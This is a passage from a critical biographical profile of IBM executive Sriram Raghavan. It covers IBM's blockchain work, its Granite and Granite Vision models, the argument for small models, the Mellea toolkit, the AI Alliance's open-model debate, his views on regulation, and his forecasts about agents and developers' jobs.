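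In a joint interview with The Hindu, Raghavan argued that companies had to build the core of blockchain technology in the open, because it could not spread without a common base. IBM built its blockchain products on an open-source project, Hyperledger Fabric, but the project attracted few outside developers. Ledger Insights found that the 13 most active contributors to the January 2021 release had made 79% of the code changes, and 12 of them worked for IBM.

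The business was already shrinking by then. In February 2021 CoinDesk reported that IBM had cut its blockchain staff by up to 90%, according to Axios' *IBM cuts back on blockchain* (2021). IBM denied this, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM denies claim it greatly scaled back its blockchain unit* (2021). Ledger Insights contacted people working on the software and found that IBM had laid off staff, almost all of them on the business side, and had merged the team into its supply-chain unit. This is the most convincing of the three accounts, since CoinDesk had relied on former employees and on start-ups that were interviewing people IBM had laid off.

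A clearer failure came in November 2022, when IBM and the shipping company Maersk closed TradeLens, their ledger for tracking freight. Raghavan had cited their joint shipping work in The Hindu as an example of what blockchain could do. Maersk (2022) said that the platform worked but that "the need for full global industry collaboration has not been achieved". A shared ledger is of little use until competitors agree to share it, and better software does not solve that problem. IBM ended support for its Blockchain Platform software in April 2023 and moved customers to a support service for Hyperledger Fabric, which it was still maintaining in 2024.

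Raghavan told Quartz that AI and blockchain would both become mainstream in India "in a big way". He was right about AI, but IBM's blockchain business declined.

### Satellites, universities and career advice

The AI project Raghavan talked about most was for farming. IBM had used soil sensors to help a winery save water, but sensors cost too much for most Indian farms. In a November 2016 interview with Pramanik and Krishnan, *Education a big focus for us in India. We see huge opportunity*, he proposed putting instruments on one plot and combining their readings with weather data to advise on the rest. He later described a system that used satellite data alone. He said the lab had completed three pilots with Indian companies, on crops including potatoes and sugarcane. The pilots covered advice to farmers, pests and diseases, and crop yields.

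He told The Hindu that the system could predict soil moisture half a metre down with "95%-plus accuracy". Without a published test, this figure is unverified and its meaning is unclear. It might mean that the estimates were within 5% of the true value, or that the system could tell dry soil from wet 95% of the time. Satellites detect moisture only near the surface, so an estimate for half a metre down has to come from a model.

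The university partnerships are easier to confirm. IBM announced one with IIT Bombay on 12 September 2018 and another with IIT Delhi on 29 November. Both institutes joined the AI Horizons Network, IBM's group of partner universities, and IIT Bombay was its first member outside North America, according to Analytics India Magazine's *IIT Delhi joins IBM's AI Horizons Network to accelerate new tech research*. The News Minute reported in *IBM, IIT Bombay collaborate to accelerate AI research in India* that professors and graduate students at IIT Bombay would work with IBM's scientists. IISc (2023) announced the renewal of that partnership five years later.

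Raghavan was fairly measured about AI. In IBM's *We are definitely going to see a lot of interplay between AI and blockchain*, he said Indian companies were "still early in the journey", with customer support and retail furthest along. *Disruptive Technologies* (2019), his slides for a legal audience, attributed the revival of AI to the success of "narrow" systems specialised for tasks such as translation or face recognition. According to the slides, AI next had to become explainable, ethical and secure, and require less data.

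He said less about jobs. In the 2016 interview he remarked that "career advisers can be replaced with automated career advisers", but he was thinking mostly of students who had no adviser at all. He told FactorDaily that millions of them got no help finding out which skills they lacked or where to apply, and that software could provide this help online. He admitted that IBM did not yet have enough information about individual candidates to do this. In The Hindu's joint interview, the prediction that AI will create many more jobs than it destroys came from Michael Karasick, who ran IBM's global labs, as did the answers about bias.

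Raghavan wanted privacy regulation because people lose control of their data once someone else has it. As a researcher, he was more interested in a technical problem. Companies that join a shared ledger create a pool of data that AI could learn from, but they join on the understanding that their secrets are safe, so the AI would have to learn from the data without exposing it.

### Handing over the lab

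IBM promoted Raghavan to Vice President for IBM Research AI in early 2019. His résumé dates the promotion to February, and Mohapatra described it as recent in March in *This techie holds the key to IBM's huge bet on the Watson AI platform*. The job took him to New York, according to the Times of India report, which survives in a repost on the MacSurfer website. He later returned to a post based in India.

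Gargi Dasgupta succeeded Raghavan as director of IBM Research India. She had been the lab's senior manager for cognitive services and worked on data mining, machine learning and distributed systems. She had moved back from the United States in 2004 to work at IBM Research in Delhi, according to the profile *From AI to Blockchain*, and was the first woman to run the Indian lab.

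## Leading IBM's AI research, then moving to IBM Software (2019 to 2026)

When Raghavan took over IBM Research AI in 2019, IBM sold much of its AI under the name Watson, after the program that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. His job covered AI research at all thirteen of IBM's labs. According to IBM, he set the technical agenda, oversaw the researchers, and worked with a dozen universities and with the commercial divisions that put the results into products. His staff grew from several hundred to over 600, according to IBM's 2023 profile, and then to over 750, according to a later one. The later profile also names him as IBM chair of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Neither profile describes his decisions, so it is hard to tell which changes of direction were his.

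The biggest change was the turn to language models. In September 2022 he told Shinde, in *AI has moved from experiment to adoption*, that AI growth had reached an inflection point, and cited an IBM study that put average adoption at 35 to 42%. ChatGPT came out two months later. By October 2024 he was promoting Granite 3.0, part of IBM's family of AI models for business. Its two main models had 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. IBM had trained them on over 12 trillion tokens of text and code. He gave these figures in SiliconANGLE's *Boosting business ROI* (2024), which disclosed that IBM had sponsored the coverage.

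### Granite Vision, a model that reads documents

SystemT extracted facts from text, but much of what a company wants to extract is in tables, charts and scanned forms. IBM built a small model for these. *Granite Vision* (2025) describes the model and lists Raghavan under "IBM Research Leadership", separately from the core contributors, which suggests he oversaw the work but did not do the engineering.

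The model has about 3 billion parameters. An encoder turns the image into numbers, a projector converts them into a form a language model can use, and a Granite language model with 2 billion parameters writes the answer. The team first trained the projector alone, then together with the language model, and used finer image grids towards the end. The projector draws on several layers of the encoder, which helps with small details on a page.

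Good training data was scarce. The most commonly used set of questions about documents had only 10,000 images, so IBM made its own. It started with DocFM, a collection of 85 million pages taken mostly from PDFs that web crawlers had found, plus Wikipedia articles and company sustainability reports. (Sustainability Magazine (2025) gives the figure as 85 million PDFs, but the figure is for pages.) The team converted charts into tables and replaced pictures with captions, then used Mixtral, another company's text-based language model, to generate 20 million question-and-answer pairs from a sample of 2.4 million pages.

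Charts needed more care because a model that sees only a chart's underlying table can't generate questions about "the red line", and it tends to generate easy questions, such as the value of a single point. The team therefore chose the colours and markers in advance and added them to the table. They also used ordinary code to add rows and columns with sums, averages and differences, which led to harder questions and gave Mixtral correct arithmetic to copy. The full training set for documents contained about 13 million images and 80 million instructions.

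*Granite Vision* reports the best results among models of similar size on standard document tests. The model also did well on LiveXiv, which uses recent papers that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. These are IBM's own comparisons. The team left Mixtral's made-up answers in the training data, because filtering them out did not improve the model enough to justify the extra computation. If a caption was wrong, the model may have learned the mistake.

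Granite 4 followed in October 2025, and the site labindex lists another Granite 4 release in April 2026. Most language models are transformers, which store information about every earlier token, so their memory use grows with the length of the text. Granite 4 combines a transformer with a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. According to labindex, this cut memory use by 70% and doubled the speed. The site also reports that the largest version scored 23 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. That is far below the leading models. Granite is best understood as a cheap, documented model for routine business tasks.

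### The case for small models

Raghavan made his fullest public argument for small models at the University of Notre Dame. The conference took place on 6 to 8 October 2025, according to ThinkND's *Generative Computing*. (His host introduced him as having a Stanford PhD, but also gave him 25 years at IBM, about four too many, so the introduction does not settle whether he has one.)

In the talk, published as ThinkND's *RISE AI, Part 7*, he said that if a model scores within 0.02 of a rival at a fiftieth of the cost, a business "will take it every day". He expected companies to use a very large model to plan work and many small ones to do individual tasks. He thought both would be chosen over models of 100 to 200 billion parameters, which need several expensive chips.

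Small differences in accuracy matter more when an AI agent has to complete many steps in a row. If one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 96%, and a single mistake ruins the job, the first finishes 67% of 20-step jobs and the second 44%. Raghavan's answer is to give small models narrow, well-defined tasks and leave the planning to a large one. That is sensible, but a company still has to test whether the small model is good enough at each task.

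He also told the audience that the largest Granite 4 model had fewer than 10 billion parameters and would run on most of their laptops. According to labindex, it has 32 billion parameters and uses 9 billion at a time. Using fewer reduces computation, but the machine still has to store all 32 billion, which takes about 32 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, more than most laptops have.

Eye on AI's *Why IBM Is Betting Everything on Small AI Models* (April 2026) summarised his claim that an IBM model with 8 billion parameters could match GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on code and mathematics through inference-time scaling. This means using more computing on each answer, for instance by making several attempts and picking the best. Both rival models dated from 2024, and the extra attempts offset some of the computing saved by using a smaller model.

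In the episode, Raghavan also discussed IBM's decision to train Granite directly instead of distilling it, which would have meant teaching it to imitate a larger model. His reasons included knowing where the training data came from. IBM did not train every Granite model this way. Granite Vision learned from questions and answers generated by Mixtral, and Raghavan said at Notre Dame that IBM had distilled its Granite Guardian safety models from a general-purpose model.

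IBM has an interest in this argument because the models it makes are small. On the day of the talk, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic, which makes very large models, so IBM could supply the mix Raghavan recommended.

### Programs instead of prompts

In the Notre Dame talk, Raghavan argued that developers building agents should treat a language model as one component of an ordinary program, an approach IBM calls generative computing. Most developers control an agent with a prompt, a long set of instructions in English. Raghavan showed one that told the model not to hallucinate because "my career depends on this". He said such prompts are hard to test and often stop working when a company changes models.

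IBM's open-source toolkit for this is Mellea. Suppose an agent has to write an email in lowercase. A developer can put that requirement in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. With Mellea, the program has the model write the email, checks the letters with a line of ordinary code, and tries again if the check fails. If the model succeeds 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. In practice the chance may be higher, because a model may repeat the same mistake. Code also can't easily check whether an email is tactful. Mellea can use a language model for that check, but this brings back some of the uncertainty.

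Raghavan reported that an internal IBM agent for checking compliance was only 33% accurate with a small Granite model. After IBM rewrote the agent with Mellea, the small model did as well as a Llama model almost nine times its size. A second agent also improved sharply. Two agents that IBM chose itself are weak evidence, but it is plausible that the rewriting helped by moving decisions such as "if this happens, do that" out of the model and into code, which handles them reliably.

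He said the way forward was "high level declarative languages", in which a developer calls a function such as "summarise this contract" and the system decides whether to run a prompt, a small model or an add-on to a larger one. His Stanford query language and SystemT had worked in a similar way. However, SystemT's optimizer could choose among plans that gave the same result, while two language models may give different answers to the same request.

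He also drew a lesson from probabilistic databases, which store uncertain facts along with the probability that each is true. He said researchers did excellent work on them, but industry did not adopt them because ordinary developers could not understand the probabilities. He admitted that IBM had not yet worked out how to present a language model's uncertainty usefully to developers.

### Open models and the AI Alliance

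In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with about 50 other organisations to promote open AI development. Raghavan, one of its spokesmen, told Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, that openness should cover safety standards, benchmarks and data as well as models. The Alliance had not yet defined "open", and he wanted a working group to set out different levels of openness.

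The strongest argument against open models is that once people have downloaded the weights, the maker can't take them back or stop people from removing the safeguards or using the model for fraud or cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI, Google and Amazon gave both safety and competition as reasons for keeping their models closed.

Raghavan replied to this objection in a VentureBeat interview, preserved in AIPressRoom's *IBM, Meta launch AI Alliance with over 50 tech members*. He said the Alliance was not minimising the risks, but did not think the answer was to leave AI to a "small group of institutions building models" and then over-regulate it. Instead, he said, developers should agree openly on how to measure whether a model behaves safely. This is a good argument against secrecy in testing but a weaker one for releasing the weights, because a shared test can show that a model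 is dangerous without anyone publishing the model, and no test can undo a release.

Other critics doubted that the founders were as open as they claimed. Lazzaro cited researchers who had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* criticised both companies over their treatment of workers. IBM has a better case than Meta on licensing, since it releases Granite under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the models and use them commercially. According to All Things Open's *Why small models are making a big impact in AI accessibility*, IBM also publishes records of its training data and has given three tools to the Linux Foundation, including Docling, the program that converted DocFM's pages.

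By September 2024 the Alliance had 117 members. Annunziata (2024), in *Open Source AI*, reported growing agreement that an open model should come with at least its architecture, trained weights and documentation. A definition of open-source AI systems would take longer, so the question Raghavan had raised was only partly settled. IBM stands to gain from open models whatever the definition, because it sells software and consulting that companies can use with many models, and free models put pressure on rivals that charge for theirs.

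### Trust and regulation

Raghavan supports regulation in principle. At a seminar in Chennai, while still at IBM Research, he called it "not a question of if, but how", according to DT Next's *Use AI for transformation, says IBM research VP Sriram Raghavan*. He said India should not copy European or American rules, and wanted separate guardrails for fields such as healthcare, finance and education.

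Rules for each field can be stricter for medical diagnosis than for film recommendations, where mistakes matter less. But a general-purpose model can be used in many fields. One that drafts letters for a hospital may also help a criminal write malicious software, which healthcare rules would not cover. DT Next's report includes no reply from Raghavan to this objection. Different rules in each country also make compliance harder, and IBM sells help with it. At Notre Dame he described "regulatory packs" that specify what evidence a particular law requires and how often to monitor a system.

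He told the Chennai audience that AI "just knows what is likely", with no sense of right or wrong. That is a useful warning against trusting an answer because it sounds fluent, but it oversimplifies how current models learn. As he explained at Notre Dame, developers also train models by checking their code and mathematics and rewarding correct answers.

His most practical advice was about agents, whose mistakes can change things in other software. In one example, a user asks for the monthly payment on a mortgage and also mentions a separate investment. The model may put a figure from the investment into the mortgage calculation. The software accepts the request because its format is correct, and returns the wrong payment. IBM trained Granite Guardian, a model that checks another model's inputs and outputs, to catch such errors. He also warned that an agent might overwhelm a company's database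 with queries.

Raghavan has no known public position on human extinction from AI or on people permanently losing control of it. He has said little about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Eye on AI lists "safety alignment" among his reasons for not distilling Granite, and his remarks about agents concern faults that a company could contain with permissions and monitoring.

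### The move to IBM Software

Raghavan left IBM Research between October 2025 and May 2026, probably in the spring. Eye on AI still introduced him as a vice president at IBM Research on 19 April 2026, although the recording may have been older. By 29 May, IBM listed him as General Manager of IBM Software, India, and of the Software Innovation Lab. IBM has not published a start date. The MIT-IBM lab's website still showed his old title in August, but IBM's profile is more reliable.

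It is also unclear who succeeded him. Jay Gambetta became director of all of IBM Research on 1 October 2025 (Krishna, 2025, *IBM Names New Director of IBM Research*), but that is a more senior post.

Raghavan now runs software engineering and product management across several development centres in India and works with the sales teams there. The Software Innovation Lab is a global group of scientists and engineers that develops new features for IBM's software and helps turn research into products. Before joining the software business, Raghavan was responsible for transferring research to it.

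One of his first public statements in the new post was about sovereign AI, which usually means AI that a country or organisation controls. On 31 July 2026 IBM (2026) announced a collaboration with Sarvam, an Indian company that trains its own language and voice models. Raghavan said that sovereign AI "is not simply about where AI runs" and that organisations needed control over how they govern, deploy and operate it. He is right that a data centre in India does not guarantee control, since a foreign supplier may still run the software. An Indian ministry that used IBM Sovereign Core, the product he was promoting, would still depend on an American company for updates and support. The announcement covered pilots and demonstrations, so it does not show how much control customers would have in practice.

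### Agents and developers' jobs

In November 2026 Raghavan told Business Standard that the world could eventually have as many as two billion AI agents, with AI writing half of all code (*AI will create more software, transform developers' roles*, 2026). He gave no date for the agents. An IBM press release from the week before cited a Gartner forecast that the average Fortune 500 company would use over 150,000 agents by 2028. That is about 75 million across the 500 companies, so two billion would require much wider use.

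He expected developers to spend less time writing code and more time "monitoring, reviewing and critiquing" what AI wrote. He did not think this would make them redundant, and compared the change to chip design, where software automated much of the work. Engineers went on to design more complex chips, and the world makes more chips than ever.

The comparison shows that automation and growing output can go together, but employment also depends on how much work each product takes. Suppose companies produce three times as much software and each program needs 80% less human work. Total human work then falls by 40%, since 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If output grows sixfold instead, total work rises by 20%. Raghavan offered no figures for either quantity. IBM's own record is also mixed. Scientific American noted that the company had frozen hiring for thousands of back-office jobs it expected AI to take over.

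Raghavan had said at Notre Dame that formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, had less impact on most software than on hardware. Software may therefore need more human reviewers for a while, which supports his view of the developer's new role. But he also expected formal methods to help train AI to write better code, which could later reduce that need.

He was less keen on human review in cybersecurity. He said companies had to use AI in their defences because attackers would use it too, and that anyone who waited for a person to approve every fix was "going to be behind". But a faulty automatic fix can shut down a system. A reasonable compromise would be to automate routine fixes that are easy to reverse and keep people in charge of the rest.

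He recommended dealing with agents' unintended actions by tightening control of their identities, permissions and access to internal systems. Six days earlier, IBM (2026) had announced products for this purpose that record who owns each agent and give it short-lived credentials that a company can revoke. His concern predates the announcement, although the timing makes the advice look like a sales pitch. At Notre Dame a year before, he had asked whether an agent should inherit all of an employee's access or only what it needs for the task. Limiting access is sound advice whoever sells the tools, because it reduces the damage an agent can do when it makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over. An agent can still misuse the access it needs for its job.
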